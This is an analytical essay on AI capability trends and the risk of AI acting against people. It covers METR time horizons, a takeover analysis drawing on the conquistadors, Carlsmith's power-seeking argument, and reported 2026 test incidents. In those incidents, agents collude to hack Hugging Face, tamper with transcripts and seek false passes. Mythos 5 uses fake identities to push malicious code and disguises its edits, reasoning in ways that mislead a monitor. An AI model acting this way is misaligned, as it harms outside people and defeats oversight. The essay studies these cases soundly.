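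The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. An AI with a 50% success rate can also have very different chances of success on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

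### Long tasks and judgement

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. It reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

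AI models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites a likely reason from MIT Technology Review. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and this is easiest when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction when nobody will know for a year whether it was good.

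Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar weakness by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. GPT-6 Astra, for example, limited the length of answers in a pilot experiment so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

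The November round tested six models, including newer ones, and again none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

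The total failure to meet the standard is less decisive than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed a chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, AI will keep failing the ones that remain. The test is still good evidence about what remains difficult, and the large difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is a reason not to read too much into benchmarks.

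### From 27 hours to a year of work

If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the time until they reach a target is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each one takes. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to 27 hours. A work-month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
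|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | about 9 months, or September 2027 | about 18 months, or mid-2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | about 22 months, or autumn 2028 | about 43 months, or mid-2030 |

Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and projected that the horizon would reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. With the horizon now starting from 27 hours, even the slower pace would reach a work-month before late 2028.

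The calculation depends on the pace staying constant. It could slow if money or chips run short, or speed up if AI takes over more of AI research. The calculation also depends on 27 hours being about right, and on tasks that last a month or a year being longer versions of the ones METR has tested. That last assumption is the least certain. METR counts something as a long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Most projects that take a person a year also involve other people and goals that change along the way, which the original test tasks leave out. The targets are also 50% horizons, so a model that reached the work-year mark would still fail half the tasks of that length.

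An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the pace. If the true horizon today were ten times shorter, at 2.7 hours, every date in the table would be 3.3 doublings later, which is a year at the faster pace and nearly two years at the slower one. Switching from the faster pace to the slower one, with the same starting point, delays the work-year horizon by 21 months.

### Can the hours be trusted?

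Horizons are hardest to measure near a benchmark's ceiling, because there are few tasks that the best models still fail. METR's suite of January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The following month, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12 hours literally. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, which is about 3.6 doublings, or just over a year of progress at the recent pace. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The November update added longer tasks to address this, but the problem will return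 as models master those too.

Nathan Witkin doubts METR's whole approach. In *Against the METR graph*, published by the newsletter Transformer, he argues that the human times are badly inflated. METR recruited its testers largely through its staff's professional contacts, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. The testers also lacked prior context for each problem. When METR compared contractors with the engineers who maintain its own software, the engineers fixed the same problems 5 to 18 times faster. Solutions to some of the tasks are also on the internet, and the models may have memorised them. On the messiest half of the tasks, those most like real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

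METR partly agrees, saying that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take and suggesting that readers think of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Other choices bias the horizons downward. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and when ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Uncertainty about the human times changed the horizons considerably but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, even though they did worse on the messy ones.

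Witkin replies that the errors may not be the same for all tasks. If METR overstates the length of long tasks more than short ones, it also overstates how fast AI is improving. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias, in which stronger people attempted the harder tasks. Between March 2025 and November 2026 the horizon rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours, about five doublings in twenty months. If METR had made only the longest tasks look ten times longer than they are, the real increase would be to 2.7 hours, which is 1.7 doublings, or about one a year. The trend since 2019 would change much less because it covers many more doublings. There is no evidence of a bias that large and uneven, but the seven-month pace is safer to rely on than the 3.6-month one.

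Data from inside the AI companies raise the same worry about pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models handle in real research at OpenAI and Google with the length predicted by extrapolating METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A 33-fold error in the starting point is five doublings, or 18 months at the faster pace. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart implied. Four months is a short record, and some of the error may come from converting scores on Epoch's index into horizons to make the predictions. But these are the only figures here from AI companies' everyday research, and they are much less dramatic than METR's.

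### Why twice the hours isn't twice the ability

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection, which would apply even if every measurement were perfect. Lewis argues that there is no scale for ability on which every unit represents the same amount. Temperature has such a scale, since the step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 30 to 40. By contrast, it would be silly to say that someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is 50% better at maths than someone who scores four, though they are probably better.

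Time horizons have this problem too. An hour is always the same length, but treating hours as units of ability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Measured in hours, that one release was a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. If each doubling counts as an equal step instead, it was a little over one step among many. Epoch's index shows AI improving in a fairly straight line while METR's hours curve upwards, and Lewis regards these as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

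Doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The historical trend includes that easy stretch, which models passed in about 2024. That gives some reason to expect slower doublings afterwards, so the faster pace since then is more striking if it is real.

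Lewis's argument is compatible with forecasting when models will pass a 167-hour test. But it implies that a doubled horizon doesn't make AI twice as dangerous, and that a straight-line trend is no reason for comfort either. The value of a higher score depends on the use. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfect, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could transform the world even if it usually fails. An AI adversary might need both kinds of ability. Finding a weakness in a bank's software is like making a breakthrough, because failed attempts may do the attacker little harm and one success may be enough. Hiding from investigators for a year is more like flying a plane, because it may require almost perfect reliability.

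### What it would take to overpower people

A single AI that could do a year of skilled work would still be a long way from overpowering a state, but many copies of it could come closer. As an invented example, suppose there were 10,000 copies, each working five times as fast as a person and never stopping. A week has 168 hours, about 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so together they would do as much work as about 210,000 full-time employees. That is the workforce of a very large company, but it is still small compared with a major country's army and civil service.

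Adding copies lets an AI do more work at once, but it doesn't directly lengthen the tasks it can do. A thousand copies could search a thousand programs for security holes, but a long campaign in which each move depends on the last is harder to divide. Copies also tend to fail at the same tasks. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of completing a task, at least one of ten would almost certainly succeed. But GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and ten copies would have failed too. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, and in Epoch's test the models often chose their own work over something better.

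Human organisations show that this limit isn't absolute. Governments complete projects lasting decades with employees who mostly work on short tasks, because managers break up the work and fit the results together. An AI organisation might do the same, but it would be weakest at managing, which depends on the kind of judgement that METR and Epoch found lacking.

Copies also need chips and electricity that somebody else owns, so an AI adversary would have to steal computing power, rent it with stolen or earned money, or use what its owners had already given it. All the tasks in METR's main 2025 suite could be solved by typing commands into a computer, so the suite didn't measure physical work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI without hands could hire or deceive people to act for it, but they could refuse or call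 the police.

The tests differ most clearly from a real conflict in that no humans defend themselves against the AI. METR listed ways in which its original tasks were easier than real work. None of the tasks involved other agents, very few penalised a single mistake, and the surroundings usually stayed the same unless the AI changed them. A struggle with a government would reverse all of these conditions, and the AI would face opponents who learn from each attempt and have AI systems of their own. An AI with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks may therefore have a much shorter one against a determined opponent.

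The gap can also close without any improvement in AI. If a bank lets AI agents move money without approval, or a ministry loses the staff who could run its systems by hand, the AI needs less ability to do the same damage. So we can't tell how close a model is to overpowering anyone by measuring the model alone.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI may not need a large advantage over humans to take over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, argued this in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the capital of the Aztec Empire, which ruled several million people, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several ports in the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including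 Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He took Malacca with little more than a thousand men.

None of them had anything like modern weapons, and they knew little about the places they attacked. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a large region quickly. If so, an AI might become a threat without being far ahead of humanity or controlling much of the world's wealth.

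Readers replied that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital before the final siege, and an epidemic had helped set off the civil war that was dividing the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Afonso's case is the best answer to the objection, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Afonso conquered much less, since Portugal held ports and sea lanes while the large inland states survived.

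The famous ratio of 500 men to several million people is also misleading. By the final siege, Cortés had roughly a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, especially from Tlaxcala, who had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using the Spaniards, and for a while they were. These alliances make the conquest less surprising, but it is still relevant to AI because an AI could also gain allies, by paying people or by helping one side in an existing quarrel.

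Kokotajlo's cases are also all successful conquests. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four survived. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 and failed. Three successes are enough to show that such conquests are possible, which is all Kokotajlo claims, but estimating how often they succeed would require counting the failures too.

The largest difference between the conquistadors and an AI is what they depend on. Cortés's men could eat local food and fight with weapons they carried, and ships brought them reinforcements. An AI runs on machines that its opponents own and supply with power. It would know far more about those opponents than Cortés knew about the Aztecs, because it would have learned from centuries of their writing. It might use that knowledge to get machines they couldn't switch off. The conquistadors never had to solve that problem, so they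 are a useful comparison only for what could happen after an AI had solved it.

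## Judging whether today's systems act against people

An AI system could have the advantages Cortés had in Mexico without sharing his intention to conquer, so we have to examine its behaviour separately from its ability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

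An adversary means to do harm, while a careless agent does harm in pursuit of something else. A courier who speeds past a school because he is late is dangerous, as is a driver who swerves at the children, but the courier will slow down if somebody moves his deadline. Investigators infer an AI model's motive from whether it stops when someone makes the harm plain, whether it does damage its task doesn't call for, and whether it hides its actions from the people in charge. They also use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, which may be incomplete.

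### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

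Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scoring program, and for about 60 it was the main motive. The agents could already produce correct flags, but they believed that a second check would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and got full marks.

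The attack wasn't an innocent mistake, though none of this suggests ill will towards Hugging Face. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Ethical objections changed the outcome only occasionally. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data.

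The agents would also ruin their own chances of passing to test something for the group. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% made small trial alterations. They wrote about fooling the scorer and getting past automated security checks, and only rarely about hiding from people. That rarity is only weakly reassuring, because the investigators had so much material that they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation also did not cover whether the agents would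 have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It later found a fourth. All four happened in mock hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

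Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, one of them leaked credentials, and the model used those to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach and tried to give up on the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a stranger's machine.

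Anthropic at first described the three July cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation after further tests and now blames biased reasoning (the models read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm).

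The tests on Mythos 5 are the best evidence for this. Researchers showed separate copies of the model what it had seen during the incident, one item at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the items as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had described them that way only about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding strong signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, about as often as without those signs. When a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

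Permission was the deciding factor for Opus 4.7. It acted against the real company in 69% of replays, but in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and never when a note from the operator forbade it.

A plain statement stopped both models, which is what we would expect of careless agents. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described their question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. All these results come from a company judging its own products, though METR has agreed to investigate the four cases independently.

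### The fake identities in AISI's test

AISI's case is harder to explain as carelessness. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the attempts, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

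AISI concluded that the model did all this to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led it to infer that no legitimate solution existed. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in models from other companies.

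### Reckless, hostile or a product of the tests?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents show more about containment than about attackers. There are good reasons for this view. Testers asked the models to hack, removed the usual safeguards, and gave many of them tasks they could not complete honestly. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

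Poor containment gave the models the opportunity but doesn't explain why they took it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew it was a real company outside their task. Other models said they were in a simulation, but acting on that belief was reckless even if it was right, just as it is reckless for a hunter to fire at a shape because it is probably a deer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model has written that nothing around it is real. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

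Anthropic later tested its models in a simulation of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke them, so the absolute rates are not very informative. The drop is more informative, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. If they are only noticing the test, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

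Hostility has the least support. Nearly everything the investigators describe served the assigned task, an attempt to get credit for it, or other agents doing the same. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own four cases. One of its experiments also points to a more mundane cause, reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained in conditions that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. So training that rewards cheating on exercises can make a model more willing to attack outsiders, even without anything like hatred.

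Recklessness therefore fits the evidence best, though in a narrow sense some agents were already adversaries of particular people. The Hugging Face agents sought a false pass, which they knew OpenAI didn't want, and Mythos 5 tried to trick a maintainer who was blocking it. That is far from working against people in general. Whether such habits would grow into a search for power is a theoretical question that we can't settle from these transcripts.

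### Nine in 43, or one in 120 million?

Reckless behaviour might still be too rare to worry about, and the published figures seem to conflict on how rare it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Yet the company's first search of its own records found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

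| Cases | Out of | Rate | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 runs | 43 runs of Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 21% | How often one model oversteps when it has a hard task, open internet access and no safeguards |
| 3 incidents | about 141,000 hacking-test transcripts in which internet access seemed possible | 1 in 47,000 | How often Anthropic's hacking tests led to a real break-in |
| 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million | How often a real break-in occurred across a very broad sample of Anthropic's tests and training |

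Most of the difference comes from how often the systems had internet access. Every AISI run had open access, while most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of any. An automated first pass found signs of access in 9.2 million transcripts, and four incidents among those is a rate of about one in 2.3 million. The two also counted different things. AISI counted actions that went beyond the test, most of which had little effect, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

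The 21% figure comes from 43 runs, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. And the figure applies to only one model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

The true rates could be higher than these very low figures if the search missed cases. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but a search that misses half of such cases would still find all four one time in sixteen. A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning included the claim that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, the same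 monitor flagged about 50%.

An average can also hide how sharply behaviour changes with circumstances. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack took part in it.

The bottom row of the table is reassuring for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, though it comes mainly from a company's own tests and training, not from customers' use. The top row is more relevant to someone about to give an agent a difficult job, open internet access and freedom to act on its own. Estimating the risk to society as a whole also requires the number of jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that people give agents a billion jobs a year, and that one in a million combines a hard or impossible task with open access and no working safeguards. If agents overstep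 in 21% of those 1,000 jobs, there are 210 incidents a year, or about four a week, even though the risk in any one job is about one in five million. If ten times as many jobs were set up that way, there would be ten times as many incidents, even if the models behaved the same.

### Why Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe as low

None of the incidents came near a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company thinks its models as of mid-July were unlikely to cause one through misalignment. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

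Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, so its tests should show roughly what they can do. It expects little harm from the faults it knows about. It also thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce such faults, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. A severe fault that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects little harm from that as well. If a model does misbehave, Anthropic relies on monitoring, isolation and code review to prevent catastrophic harm. It calls these safeguards "likely" to work against known or occasional faults, but only "somewhat likely" to work against an unnoticed fault that is present everywhere.

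A safety argument with several layers is stronger than any single layer, provided that the layers don't fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that testing misses a severe fault and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. If the same skill lets a model recognise tests and mislead monitors, the chance of both could be close to 10%. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. The incidents lend these worries some support, since Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed.

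METR's reviewers were more doubtful than the rating suggests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to Anthropic's alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

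METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Limited capability is a good reason not to fear a catastrophe from these particular models, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 10% chance of trying and getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model has the same propensities and safeguards but a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 5%. Mistakes about propensity also matter more as capability grows. If the 10% should have been 50%,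 the risk from the first model is still only 0.5%, but the risk from the later one is 25%.

Anthropic's rating applies to models as they stood on 15 July 2026. At the recent pace reported by Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. That doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, but reviewers of the July 2027 models will probably be less able to rely on the models' limited abilities as evidence of safety. They will need much better evidence about the models' propensities and the safeguards around them than METR found in August's report.

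## Testing the argument for a threat later this century

If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the danger later this century depends on what happens once they are much more capable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks that question into six premises. He estimates the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

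| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power against their designers' intentions than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
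| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause something like $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The systems he has in mind outperform the best people in at least some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what would happen if they had more computing power or if somebody tried to switch them off. No single system has to rule the world, just as humans have power over chimpanzees without any one human institution ruling the world.

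Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because it would make an AI's failures much harder to contain. Radioactive contamination is difficult to clean up, but it doesn't resist the people cleaning it the way a power-seeking AI might. If an AI running an electrical grid wrongly cuts off one town in a storm, engineers can correct it, but it has a reason to stop them if its plans also include keeping control of the grid.

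### Will anyone build such systems?

Carlsmith thought in 2021 that giving the first premise a probability below 10% would be strangely confident. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons since then suggests the probability should be higher. The best objection is that models are still weak at the judgement that strategy and persuasion require. That is a good reason to doubt that such systems will exist in 2028, but not that they will exist by 2070. Treating the first premise as certain raises the product of the premises' probabilities from 5.1% to 7.9%.

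This calculation keeps the other credences unchanged, though an early arrival should change some of them. One reason Carlsmith put the third premise as low as 40% was that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling AI. If the systems arrive in ten years, researchers lose most of that time. If the first premise is certain and the third is raised to 60%, the product is about 12%.

The second premise was more open to dispute in 2021. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from many specialised services, none of which has goals of its own. Carlsmith took this seriously, noting that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and that people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

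His reply was that separate services can add up to an agent. Suppose one program predicts a company's earnings, a second proposes plans to raise them, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs for other programs. Together they run the company, even though none of them has that goal. Developers have since removed much of the doubt by building agents on purpose, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in a single test. If the second premise is also certain, the product is nearly 10% and depends only on the remaining four premises.

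### Why many goals make power useful

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk.

We can see why by thinking of power as having more options. Suppose one choice keeps ten outcomes open, while another leads to a single different outcome. If an agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the eleven, the first choice is better for it ten times out of eleven, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

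Simple systems have already learned to seize resources without being rewarded for having them. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave neither team a reward for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and to take the ramps inside before the seekers could use them. The experiment doesn't show whether this tendency would survive training designed to prevent it, because OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage it.

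The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that no law of nature turns intelligent agents into conquistadors, and most people are not trying to take over anything. Carlsmith answers that whether people seek power depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and will probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People also have rivals of similar ability, laws, and moral objections to many ways of getting power. An AI much more capable than its overseers might have none of these restraints.

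Others doubt parts of the idea. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow concluded that only some of the supposedly universal subgoals are plausible. But his negative results, like the calculation with eleven outcomes, rest on the assumption that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that real AI goals will depend on what developers intend and how they train their systems. Bales and colleagues agree that both sides should pay more attention to the goals AI systems are likely to have. Goertzel's point is the strongest objection to instrumental convergence, because the idea might hold for most conceivable goals but not for the ones people actually train AI systems to have.

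A more hopeful objection, close to Franzen's, is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that wiping out humanity is wrong. In a philosophical version, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that a machine could be very good at finding means to any end. But they think a dangerous AI would need a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such an AI would not keep just any goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without changing their goals in this way. Carlsmith argues that if you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, and won't lead it to discover that it ought to win.

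### How training could leave a harmful aim in place

Designers do have a great deal of control over what they build, which chimpanzees never had over the evolution of humans. But designers don't write an AI's goals directly. In reinforcement learning, they reward behaviour, and whatever produces that behaviour gets stronger.

Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one boat-racing video game, they rewarded an AI for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an AI to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. The researchers could not have told from its behaviour in training whether its goal was to protect itself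 or just to collect shields, because both goals led to the same behaviour there.

These failures are harmless and easy to spot. The more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during development because it has worked out that bad behaviour would get it corrected. Punishment can make this worse, because, as Carlsmith notes, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

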